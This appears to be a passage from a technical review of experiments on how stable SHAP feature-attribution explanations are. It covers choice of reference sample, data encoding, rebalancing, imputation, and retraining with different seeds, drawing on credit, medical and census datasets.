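A larger reference sample makes explanations more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing it from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of pairs with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. This increase should reduce the random error in the scores to about a quarter, so the top-three lists stabilised more slowly than the scores. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of records. With 100 records, a single run explaining 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

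On Diabetes, using all 313 training records removed essentially all the variation between runs. On German Credit, the top three features for the neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs, even with all 790 records. This remaining variation comes from how SHAP samples groups of features. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 possible groups, and SHAP tried at most 1,024 of them. The other three datasets have few enough features for SHAP to try every group, so their noise probably comes from the reference sample.

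Compress Then Explain, which picks reference records that together resemble the full training data, had mixed results. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed in 32.0% of pairs with this method, compared with 42.9% without it. Changes were slightly more common on German Credit (4.9%, up from 4.4%) and Diabetes (7.3%, up from 5.9%).

Changing the data given to the explainer can also change conditional Shapley values. In a separate test on the Diabetes dataset, the leading feature changed in 5% to 6% of pairs with conditional values and 7% to 9% with interventional ones. Estimating a conditional average also involves random sampling.

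The problem was worse for a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features. SHAP's software kept ten features in each explanation, and two runs on the same patient shared only about half of them. The leading feature differed between the two runs in 34% to 38% of pairs.

Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of drawing new reference records with the effect of retraining the model with a new seed, which also changes explanations. Retraining generally changed explanations more on German Credit and Diabetes, while new reference records changed them more on the two larger datasets. A plausible reason is that models trained on 36,000 records differ less from one another than models trained on a few hundred, whereas the reference sample always had 100 records. A lender with plenty of data may therefore stabilize its explanations more by using a larger reference sample than by making its training procedure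 more stable.

### Stable scores for a different population

SHAP's documentation suggests using a clustered summary of the data, which can be built with K-Means. This method sorts the records into groups and replaces each group with its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations based on 100 such centres changed very little between runs, but on Give Me Some Credit they were far from the explanations based on the full training data. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size. Across model types, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%. The decision tree gives the cleaner comparison because the outputs of some neural networks differed between runs.

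Replacing a cluster of borrowers with its centre can hide those whose predicted risk differs most from the rest. Suppose the model puts the risk at 0.8 for borrowers with three or more late payments and at 0.2 for everyone else. A cluster contains nine borrowers with no late payments and one with four. Their average output is 0.26. The centre has 0.4 late payments, which K-Means in SHAP rounds to 0, the nearest observed value. The model's output there is 0.2, so the comparison no longer reflects the high-risk borrower.

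A lender that tested its explanations only by rerunning them would therefore prefer K-Means to random samples. K-Means would be the wrong choice if the lender wants to compare applicants with its actual past borrowers.

Deliberately changing the population has similar effects. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in hospital, using the same intensive-care database as Yuan and colleagues. They explained the network with two reference samples, one in which 8.8% of patients had died, as in the full data, and one in which 50% had.

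Blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation kept roughly the same ranks. Heart rate, lactate, platelet count and several blood-pressure measurements moved up, while creatinine, chloride, haemoglobin, temperature and the anion gap moved down. Liu and colleagues report one ranking for each mix, so some of this movement may be sampling noise. Yuan and colleagues found considerable sampling noise for the same 21 measurements.

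Merrick and Taly showed that a feature's score is an average over the reference population, so it depends on the mix of patients in that population. Suppose a patient's lactate scores +0.10 compared with survivors and −0.06 compared with patients who died. If 8.8% of the reference sample died, the score is 0.912 × 0.10 − 0.088 × 0.06, or about 0.086. If 50% died, the score is 0.02, and both scores are correct for their reference samples.

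Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that balanced data give better explanations. One reason is that when they trained new models on only the highest-ranked measurements, the rankings from balanced data generally led to better predictions. The gains were small. AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, rose from 0.733 to 0.747 with three measurements and was identical with nine. A ranking can also do well on this test by identifying measurements that predict death, even if the original model did not rely on them.

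Their other reason is that balancing the reference sample removed 11 of 14 "abnormal" points from a plot of the scores, such as an age score that broke the general trend. They treat most of these points as errors caused by the rarity of deaths. But a score can also break the trend because the model combines that patient's age with another measurement in an unusual way, so a point that disappears when the reference sample changes was not necessarily an error.

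Restricting the combinations that SHAP may test can also change the scores. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old whose loan application a model rejects. The data include both age and a life stage (young, middle or older) that age determines. Standard SHAP fills in the two separately, so it tests impossible people such as a 35-year-old in the "older" category, and it gave life stage the highest score, 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only possible combinations, life stage scored zero and age became the main reason. They calculated both sets of scores exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the difference.

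They call the original result an artefact. But on the interventional view, life stage scored above zero because the model uses it as an input, which an auditor might want to know. Their method better reflects which combinations can occur, but its score of zero does not mean that the model ignores life stage.

### Evidence from time series

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and choosing zeros, means or medians can change the scores fundamentally. Studies of time series, such as heart signals or movement recordings, have more mixed results.

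Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared two references, a series of zeros and the average training series, on five datasets and four types of classifier. They judged each explanation by altering the parts of the series it ranked highest and measuring how quickly the prediction changed. The two references usually did about equally well. Where they differed substantially, the average series was usually better, but the quality measures sometimes gave conflicting results. For one classifier on a dataset of hand movements, the average series scored better on one measure and zeros scored better on another.

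Two explanations of similar quality can have different scores, because they can highlight different parts of a series that both matter. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, compared the scores directly. They kept the model fixed and explained one case from each of four datasets with ten different reference sets. Kernel SHAP's scores varied the most. The scores from their own method, which scores groups of related variables over whole stretches of time, varied much less.

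Scoring larger blocks can average out some of the variation, but it also makes the explanation less detailed. Kim and Park spread each block's score evenly over its points before comparing runs, so the coarser methods' scores could vary less. They used only one case per dataset, so the result may not hold for other cases.

### Changing the people whose predictions are explained

Liu and colleagues also changed which patients' predictions they explained. They kept the balanced reference sample but cut the explained group from 8,982 patients to 1,579, so that half were patients who had died. Creatinine, chloride and temperature moved back up the ranking, and heart rate moved back down. SHAP's overall ranking is based on each variable's average absolute score across the explained patients, so it can change even if no individual score does.

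Two more abnormal points disappeared at this step, most likely because those patients were no longer in the group. Liu and colleagues describe the disappearance as a correction, but a patient's scores do not depend on which other patients the researchers explain.

This sensitivity to the explained population can be useful for monitoring. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the distribution of scores in the original population with the distribution among new cases, while the model stays the same. Their detector works in three steps:

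1. Calculate the scores for a set of cases from the original population and for the new cases.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to tell, from the scores alone, which set a case belongs to.
3. Check the classifier's AUROC. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot tell the sets apart. A clearly higher value indicates a shift, and the classifier's coefficients show which features are involved.

The method does not require outcomes, so a lender could use it before any of the new loans are due. It can also detect changes in the data that leave the distribution of predictions the same. For example, suppose the model is $f=x_1+x_2$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the original data and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges are swapped in the new data, the outputs have the same distribution as before. But if the original population remains the reference, the scores for $x_1$ move from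 between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and the scores for $x_2$ fall by the same amount.

If the lender updated the reference sample to match the new applicants, both sets of scores would return to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the shift would disappear. A monitoring system of this kind therefore needs a fixed reference sample.

Mougan and colleagues also tested a change in how two features vary together. They drew 50,000 cases with uncorrelated features and 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and trained a model to predict the product of the two features. Statistical tests on each feature separately detected no difference between the two samples ($p=0.33$ and $p=0.60$), but the same tests on the SHAP scores did ($p<10^{-147}$). This comparison favours the SHAP scores, because measuring the correlation between the features would also have revealed the change.

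Monitoring the scores can also avoid false alarms from changes in features the model does not use, if the features are independent or the scores are interventional. With conditional scores and correlated features, an unused feature can still receive a score and cause a false alarm.

The method cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs, the model's outputs and the scores all stay the same. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method does not overcome proofs that, in general, nobody can predict a decline in a model's performance from unlabelled data.

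The later thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* uses the same kind of classifier to compare demographic groups. A model fails its test of "equal treatment" if the classifier can predict a person's group from the scores. Suppose men have the original ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example above, and women have the swapped ones. The demographic parity gap is zero, but the classifier can separate the groups perfectly, so the model fails the test even though it applies the same formula to everyone. An auditor would still have to find out why men and women have different inputs, and whether the model should use them.

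## Experiments that change how the data are encoded and prepared

A lender preparing records to train a model may group ages into bands, merge small categories, fill in missing incomes or add artificial records of defaulters because real ones are rare. Each choice can change the model, the data that SHAP uses for comparison, or both. It can also change what a feature's name refers to.

### Grouping ages into bands

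*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary ways of coding age and race on two sets of census records from Virginia. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 in the first set (46,144 people, eight features) and whether a person has public health insurance in the second (25,524 people, 16 features). All the models were XGBoost classifiers, a common type of tree ensemble.

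For one person in the income data, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the coding of age. With exact ages, age scored 0.99 and ranked first. When they divided the age range into 12 intervals of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its interval, the score fell to 0.37 and the rank to fifth. (Elsewhere the paper gives the score for exact ages as −0.59, which is also larger in magnitude than 0.37.) In the insurance data, age mattered to the explanation for a 22-year-old, but its score became negligible once ages were grouped into intervals.

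For example, suppose four applicants are 30, 40, 40 and 50 years old, and a model lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 for each year of age. The average age is 40, so the 30-year-old's age scores +0.20. If we group the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and replace each age with the median of its band, the 30-year-old counts as 40, the same as two other applicants. The average rises to 42.5, and the 30-year-old's score falls to +0.05.

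The second explanation uses the same model formula with a different input. The model's output is 0.20 lower for a 40-year-old than for a 30-year-old, so the scores in the second explanation add up exactly to a prediction that the lender never made.

Banding can therefore reduce fidelity to the original predictions as well as change the scores. With two to seven age bands, the decision implied by the scores matched the model's original decision for 89% to 95% of people in the income data and 94% to 97% in the insurance data. The researchers chose these bands to match or beat the fidelity of equal-width ones, so ordinary bands may do worse. The test also misses large changes in output that don't cross the cut-off.

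In a larger experiment, Hwang, Bell and colleagues trained a new model for each way of grouping age into intervals, using either intervals of equal width or intervals with roughly equal numbers of people. With five or ten intervals, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places for some people in the income data. Where exact age had ranked first, age often fell three to five places. Age became more important on average as the number of intervals increased.

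The researchers split each categorical feature into yes-or-no columns, and the ranking apparently counts each column separately, which would explain how a feature can move 20 places when there are only eight features. Many of these columns probably score close to zero, where a tiny change in score can move a feature many places. A fall of three to five places from the top matters more to an applicant. Some of the movement may also come from retraining, since the researchers did not compare their results with those from models retrained on unchanged ages.

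### Merging and splitting categories

The researchers also tried six ways of coding race, four with two categories and two with three. In one set of tests on the income data, they separated one racial category from everyone else and retrained the model, and the average score for race fell each time. When the separate category was Asian, race ranked first for far fewer people, but its average score among those people was higher than with the original categories.

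In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The paper describes the model as fixed in this comparison, but in its formal definition the model is trained on the merged categories. A fixed model could still treat White and Black people differently when given their original records. A retrained model could no longer use race to tell them apart, but it could still use proxies for race.

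Either way, a score near zero for the merged feature does not rule out a difference between White and Black people. Suppose race raises the output by 0.1 for White people, lowers it by 0.1 for Black people and has no effect for anyone else. If the two groups are equally large, a model trained on the merged category would learn an average effect of zero, which would hide the 0.2 difference between them.

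Splitting a feature into columns can also change its score. Suppose an insurer's model refuses smokers over 60, and the data record smoking in two columns, "smoker" and "non-smoker". The model refuses an applicant only if the first column is 1, the second is 0 and the age is over 60. When SHAP compares a 65-year-old smoker with a 40-year-old non-smoker, the prediction changes only if all three values change. Each column therefore receives a third of the difference between the two predictions, and smoking gets two-thirds in total. If SHAP treats the two smoking columns as one feature, smoking and age get half each.

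Hwang, Bell and colleagues add up the columns' scores to get a total for race, so their totals can depend on the number of columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends a calculation modelled on the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. In the smoking example, the Owen value gives the two columns a combined score of one half.

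Another option is to code categories as single numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3. In simulations with neural networks, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that this coding gave inconsistent attributions across repetitions.

### Rebalancing the outcomes

When an outcome such as default is rare, developers often rebalance the training data. This produces a new model, unlike Liu and colleagues' rebalancing of SHAP's data.

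In an ideal case, changing the share of defaulters in the training data need not change the SHAP scores. Suppose a lender keeps all its defaulters but only a random ninth of its other borrowers, and a model learns the true probabilities in the data that remain. The odds of default in those data are nine times as high for every type of applicant. If SHAP explains the logarithm of the odds, every output rises by the same amount, which cancels out of the scores as long as the reference sample stays the same.

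It does not cancel if SHAP explains probabilities. Risks of 1% and 2% become about 8.3% and 15.5%, so the difference between them grows from one percentage point to more than seven.

SMOTE, a popular rebalancing method, departs from this ideal case because it creates artificial records between real cases of the rare outcome. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared overall SHAP rankings for models trained on German Credit with and without SMOTE. The rank correlation across 48 features was 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. This suggests that rebalancing can leave the main features largely the same, but the result comes from one dataset and one type of model, and an overall ranking can hide changes in individual explanations.

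Liu did not repeat the SHAP test with random undersampling, which discards records with the more common outcome. Undersampling distorted the predicted probabilities much more than SMOTE did. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed rates rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE and to 0.186 with undersampling.

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied how SMOTE affects the stability of a model's explanations when its inputs contain small errors. They used three datasets, covering 7,043 telephone customers (26.5% of whom cancelled), 1,000 borrowers (30% of whom were bad credit risks) and 1,470 employees (16.1% of whom left). They trained four types of tree ensemble on each dataset, with and without SMOTE. For each of 100 test cases, they made 20 copies with random noise of about 3% in the numerical features and recalculated the SHAP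 scores.

Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability is

$$\text{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right),\qquad w_j=\frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

Here $x'_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ noisy copies, and $r_j$ is the rank of feature $j$ in the original explanation. The top feature gets twice the weight of the second and three times that of the third. An index of 0.8 means the noise changed the weighted scores by an average of 20% of their original size. The table gives the averages without and with SMOTE.

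| Model | Customer cancellations | Credit risk | Employee departures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.936 → 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.808 → 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.936 → 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 → 0.870 | 0.969 → 0.956 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

Stability fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, but the falls were large only for the employee data. Changes of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, since the paper reports the LightGBM result for rebalanced employee data as 0.690, 0.700 and 0.722 in different places. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test cases but not variation from retraining or from drawing new artificial records.

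Văduva and colleagues associate the large falls with severe imbalance. The employee data have the rarest outcome but also the most features, and three datasets are too few to separate the effects of imbalance and feature count. The original random forest also identified few of the employees who left. Its explanations may have been stable partly because its predictions hardly changed with the inputs. For random forests, the index had a correlation of 0.72 with the stability of the predictions.

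The results are a reason to recheck the stability of explanations after using SMOTE, but they do not show that rebalancing generally makes explanations less stable. They also do not show how much the explanations changed between the original and rebalanced models. Two models can have different explanations for the same decision even if each model's explanations are stable.

### Filling in missing values

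Imputation fills in missing values with estimates, most simply the feature's mean. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, prove that in a linear model with one feature, a value filled in this way always scores zero because it equals the mean.

In this simple case, filling in missing values with the average also gives the model the same slope as dropping the incomplete records would. If 40% of values are missing at random, the feature's average absolute score therefore falls by about 40% in a large sample.

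This matters when one group has more missing data. Suppose income is missing for half of women and a tenth of men, and recorded incomes are equally spread in both groups. The average absolute score for income among women would be just over half the average among men, even though the model applies the same formula to everyone.

Vo and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of the values at random from four datasets and compared six imputation methods. They measured the error in the SHAP values against those of a model trained on the complete data. In California housing data with 20% missing, the method with the best predictions was not the one with the most accurate SHAP values:

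| Imputation method | Error in predictions | Error in SHAP values |
|---|---:|---:|
| MissForest (predicts missing values with random forests) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| DIMV (estimates them from a normal distribution) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| Average of the feature | 0.254 | 0.175 |

Latitude was the most important feature in the complete data, but median income was the most important after imputation, whichever method was used. On a diabetes dataset, the amount of missing data affected the SHAP errors more than the imputation method did. The errors were 0.016 to 0.021 with 20% of the data missing and 0.048 to 0.058 with 80% missing.

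XGBoost can handle missing values without imputation, and its SHAP values differed most from the originals in most tests. But the original model was a linear regression in at least some of these comparisons, so the difference may come from the type of model. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk, offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same 38 features and type of model, first with random imputation and then with none. The same six features ranked highest both times. Length of mobile phone use changed rank the most, from 25th to 34th.

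The sizes of importance scores can be wrong even when their ranking is stable. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed 40% of the values from data on 1,599 red wines and trained models to predict quality. The order of importance stayed broadly similar, but replacing missing values with averages greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the top feature. It also made the confidence intervals narrower than with complete data, even though less data was available.

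Multiple imputation fills in missing values several times, explains a model for each version and combines the results. In simulations by Golchian and Wright, its 95% intervals usually contained the correct importance about as often as they should, while those from single imputation often did not. Multiple imputation did well partly because it overstated the uncertainty while the resampling method understated it, so the two errors offset each other.

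### Whether a recoded feature is still the same feature

An explanation can give an exact age and an age band the same label. The score for "age 30" describes the effect of being 30, while the score for "under 50" describes the effect of being in a wide group, so the two scores can differ without either being wrong.

How to interpret an explanation based on age bands depends on what the model receives in use. If a lender's model receives exact ages, the explanation describes inputs that the model never had. If the lender retrained the model on bands, age may actually matter less, because the model can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 49-year-old by age.

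Missing data raise the same issue. *AICO* (2025), which proposes significance tests for features, distinguishes "observed-data" importance from "full-data" importance, which assumes that nothing is missing. Dropping incomplete records can mean measuring observed-data importance instead of full-data importance. Observed-data importance may be more relevant, however, if the same information will be missing when the model is in use.

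The same applies when a lender replaces a missing income with the average. A score of zero for income accurately describes the lender's system, which treated the applicant as average, but it is wrong as an estimate of how much the applicant's actual income would have mattered.

An auditor can keep the question constant by treating data preparation as part of the model. The auditor would enter the original record, let the lender's software band the age or fill in a missing income, and explain the final output in terms of the original features. SHAP uses only the outputs, so for a model trained on bands, age gets the same score whether the auditor enters exact ages or bands. Race would count as one feature, however many columns the software creates. If two systems' scores for the same applicant and reference sample still differed by more than sampling noise, the difference would come from how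 the systems turn records into decisions.

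## Experiments that retrain the model on other samples or seeds

A lender's records contain two credit card bills for each applicant, last month's ($x_1$) and the one before ($x_2$). People with a large bill one month usually have a large bill the next, so a model can rely on either. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.98, and the best possible risk score is $x_1+x_2$. One training run produces the model $1.2x_1+0.8x_2$, and another run with a new random seed produces $0.8x_1+1.2x_2$.

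The data can barely tell these models apart. If the weights are $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the mean squared difference from the best score is

$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)=2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

These weights produce an error of 0.0016, while the best score has a variance of 3.96. If the bills were independent, the same weights would produce an error 50 times as large, and training would be more likely to correct them.

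For an applicant whose bills are both one unit above average, both models give a risk score of 2.0. The first model's SHAP scores are 1.2 for last month's bill and 0.8 for the earlier one, and the second model's are the reverse. The applicant gets the same decision from both models but a different main reason, and both explanations are correct. Conditional SHAP values, which share credit between correlated features, make the difference smaller but don't remove the reversal. They are 1.004 and 0.996 for the first model and 0.996 and 1.004 for the second.

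An earlier paper used a similar pair of features to make a point about fidelity. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, describe a black-box model that uses only $x_2$ and a surrogate that uses only $x_1$. While the two features are perfectly correlated, the surrogate matches every prediction. If they become independent, and each is positive half the time, it matches only half. The proposed remedy is to choose the surrogate with the smallest worst-case error over a set $\Delta$ of shifts in the data:

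$$\hat E=\arg\min_{E}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb E_{p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr].$$

Here $B$ is the black-box model, $E$ is a candidate surrogate, $\ell$ is the error between them, and $p_\delta$ is the original distribution shifted by $\delta$. The surrogate then has to agree with the model on inputs where the two bills no longer vary together. This can reveal which bill a given model uses, but it cannot make the explanations of two retrained models agree, because those models use the bills differently.

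### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such reversals leave no fully satisfactory way to rank the features. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP score, and ask for three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$ in the model it describes.
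- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

("Faithful" here concerns the order of the scores. It is not the same as a surrogate's fidelity.)

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model $f$ with $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$ and another model $f'$ with $\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$. The two models of credit card bills are an example.

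Suppose a ranking had all three properties. Since it is complete, it puts one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Since it is stable, it does the same for $f'$. But being faithful to $f'$ requires putting $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, the same argument applies to $f$.

Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified that the theorem follows from the premise alone. The proof is short because the premise already contains the conflict, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often real training satisfies the premise.

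Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two features, $j$ and $k$, when they are interchangeable. Suppose swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and the model family contains a swapped version of every model. The swapped version then predicts equally well, with the two importance scores exchanged. If training also treats the features alike and never gives them equal scores, each feature ranks higher with probability one half.

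The paper extends this conclusion to any correlation above zero, but the features must also be similarly important. In one of its simulations, the outcome depended on two correlated features. When their true coefficients were equal, retrained models disagreed about their order roughly half the time, at correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. When the coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5, the models never disagreed, even at 0.95. Real loan data from Lending Club gave the same result. Three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other, and no pair was unstable.

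### How far apart the scores can be

The theorem does not give the size of the difference between the two scores. For that, Caraker and colleagues need assumptions about the training algorithm. They concentrate on gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. They also assume that the feature chosen first in a correlated group gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits over $T$ trees, while every other feature in the group gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. The ratio of their scores is then

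$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a split-count ratio of 5.3, but the ratio measured in simulations with XGBoost was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The paper therefore presents its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. A proof checked in Lean shows that the ratio follows from the assumptions, but it can't show whether the assumptions hold for XGBoost. The Lean check also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions, which were then corrected.

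The predicted ratio differs for other types of model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops features, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest, so its predicted ratio is infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, and its predicted ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. That would make the scores more stable but not necessarily the ranking, since features with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks. Caraker and colleagues did not test either prediction experimentally.

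### How often rankings change

Their most detailed experiment used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe 569 tumours with 30 measurements. They trained 50 XGBoost models and calculated a flip rate for each of the 435 pairs of features, which is how often retrained models disagree about which feature matters more. A flip rate of 50% amounts to a coin toss. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cells had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance had a flip rate of only 2%.

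The flip rate was above 10% for 162 pairs (37%) when each model had its own split into training and test records, and for 102 pairs (23%) when all the models shared one split and only the seed changed. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test set, but the training records changed too, so the comparison does not show how much the test set contributed.

Two other experiments separated the effects of the seed and the training data. Changing only the seed left 67 pairs unstable, and changing only which 80% of the records the model was trained on left 45 unstable, so either change alone is enough to cause instability. When XGBoost did no random sampling of rows or columns, it produced the same model from every seed, and the rankings never changed. Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above the 10% threshold, far more than noise in the explainer could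 account for.

To see how common the problem is, the authors trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of its 20 models disagreed with the rest on any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

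The 68% is therefore the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of rankings that change. A dataset with more features has more pairs, so it is more likely to have one that qualifies. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss a pair whose true rate is just over 10%. But by their calculation, the test also wrongly flags a pair with a true rate of 5% about 7.5% of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be 79%. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but the true share of datasets could be higher or lower than 68%.

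### Rare outcomes, missing values and repeated retraining

The next experiments used simulated data with two groups of five correlated features, so there were 20 pairs of features within groups. The authors trained 30 models under each condition and again counted the pairs with a flip rate above 10%.

| Condition | Correlation within groups | Unstable pairs out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two outcomes equally common | 0.8 | 7 |
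| One outcome three times as common | 0.8 | 19 |
| One outcome at least five times as common | 0.8 | 20 |
| No missing values | 0.9 | 12 |
| 5% missing, depending on other recorded values | 0.9 | 17 |
| 5% missing, depending on the missing value itself | 0.9 | 18 |
| 10% missing completely at random | 0.9 | 20 |

A likely reason is that rare outcomes and missing values leave less information for deciding between similar features, so more models fit about equally well. More pairs became unstable, but the highest flip rate hardly changed because the order of some pairs was close to random from the start. Credit default and fraud are usually much rarer than one case in six, so lenders may face the harder conditions. But the features were highly correlated by design, and real data with more distinct features may be less sensitive.

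Caraker and colleagues also simulated 50 rounds of retraining, adding 5% noise to the data each time. The rank correlation with the original ranking fell from 1 to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. They attribute the recovery to the noise levelling off, but they ran only one series of rounds, so it could also be chance. The experiment shows that small changes can add up to a very different ranking, but it cannot be used to predict how fast real explanations drift, because a lender's new records would not normally be noisier versions of its old ones.

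A study of education data suggests that dataset size affects how stable feature importance is across training samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, audited seven datasets and, for three of them, recorded feature importance over 100 random splits, each with 80% of the records for training. They used the coefficients of linear models and the built-in importance scores of random forests instead of SHAP or LIME. For the top features, the table gives the standard deviation of the random forest scores divided by their mean.

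| Dataset | Students | Variation in importance across splits |
|---|---:|---:|
| OULAD (online courses) | 32,593 | below 0.12 |
| UCI Student (two schools) | 649 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Higher Ed (university courses) | 145 | 0.18 to 0.41 |

None of OULAD's ten largest linear coefficients ever changed sign. In the UCI Student data, one coefficient did so in 3% of the splits, so a feature that seemed to raise grades would then seem to lower them. The datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison only suggests that size matters. The splits probably also understate how unstable the coefficients are, because any two of the training sets share about 80% of their records, while a new group of students would share none.

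The same audit shows that random splits can miss a larger change. The linear model for UCI Student explained 24% of the variation in grades when both schools were in the training data. When Ma and Zhang trained it on one school and tested it on the other, it did worse than predicting the average grade for every student. They did not measure how the importance scores changed between schools.

### Averaging over many models

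Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance:

$$\bar\varphi_j=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

The variance of the average is $1/M$ of the variance for a single model. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two features' average importance, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. To put the features in the right order 95% of the time, the number of models must be at least

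$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is a third of $\sigma$, 25 models are enough. If $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models is enough, because the two averages will still differ slightly by chance and either order will be equally likely. DASH therefore divides the observed difference between the averages by its standard error and treats the features as tied if the result is below 1.96.

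In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, single models had flip rates of 16% to 19% for features in the same group. Averaging 25 models reduced the rate to between 3% and 4%, and to below 1% in a separate simulation. Resampling the records used to explain a single model made no difference, because that only reduces noise in the explainer. Another method, which does not rank features whose confidence intervals overlap, had flip rates between 0.2% and 3.1% but left nearly half the pairs unranked.

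Real data can require averaging far more than 25 models. In the breast cancer data, the flip rate for perimeter and area was 45% with one model, 30% with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. The zero is uninformative because there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was the same. The paper's formula gives about 120 models for this pair, and by the same approximation, averages of 50 would still put the features in the wrong order about 14% of the time. In Taiwanese credit card data, two consecutive monthly bills with a correlation of 0.95 still had a flip rate of 16% after averaging 25 models.

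A tie also leaves out information about the model in use. If the lender uses $1.2x_1+0.8x_2$, last month's bill has more influence on its decisions, but DASH would report the bills as equally important because its average describes the models that the training procedure tends to produce, rather than the one the lender uses. When people need to know what a particular model does, Caraker and colleagues suggest publishing that model's scores alongside the average, with a warning.

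### Estimating the whole distribution of scores

An average doesn't show whether a feature is moderately important in every model or very important in half of them and unused in the rest. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, therefore estimate how a feature's importance is distributed across retrained models. They draw a new training set from the original records with replacement, fit a model, calculate SHAP scores for the records left out, and repeat. In each run, $U_j$ is the sum of feature $j$'s absolute scores over those records. The results are then combined into one number:

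$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

$P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. A feature ranks highly if the models use it often and its scores are large and vary little between runs.

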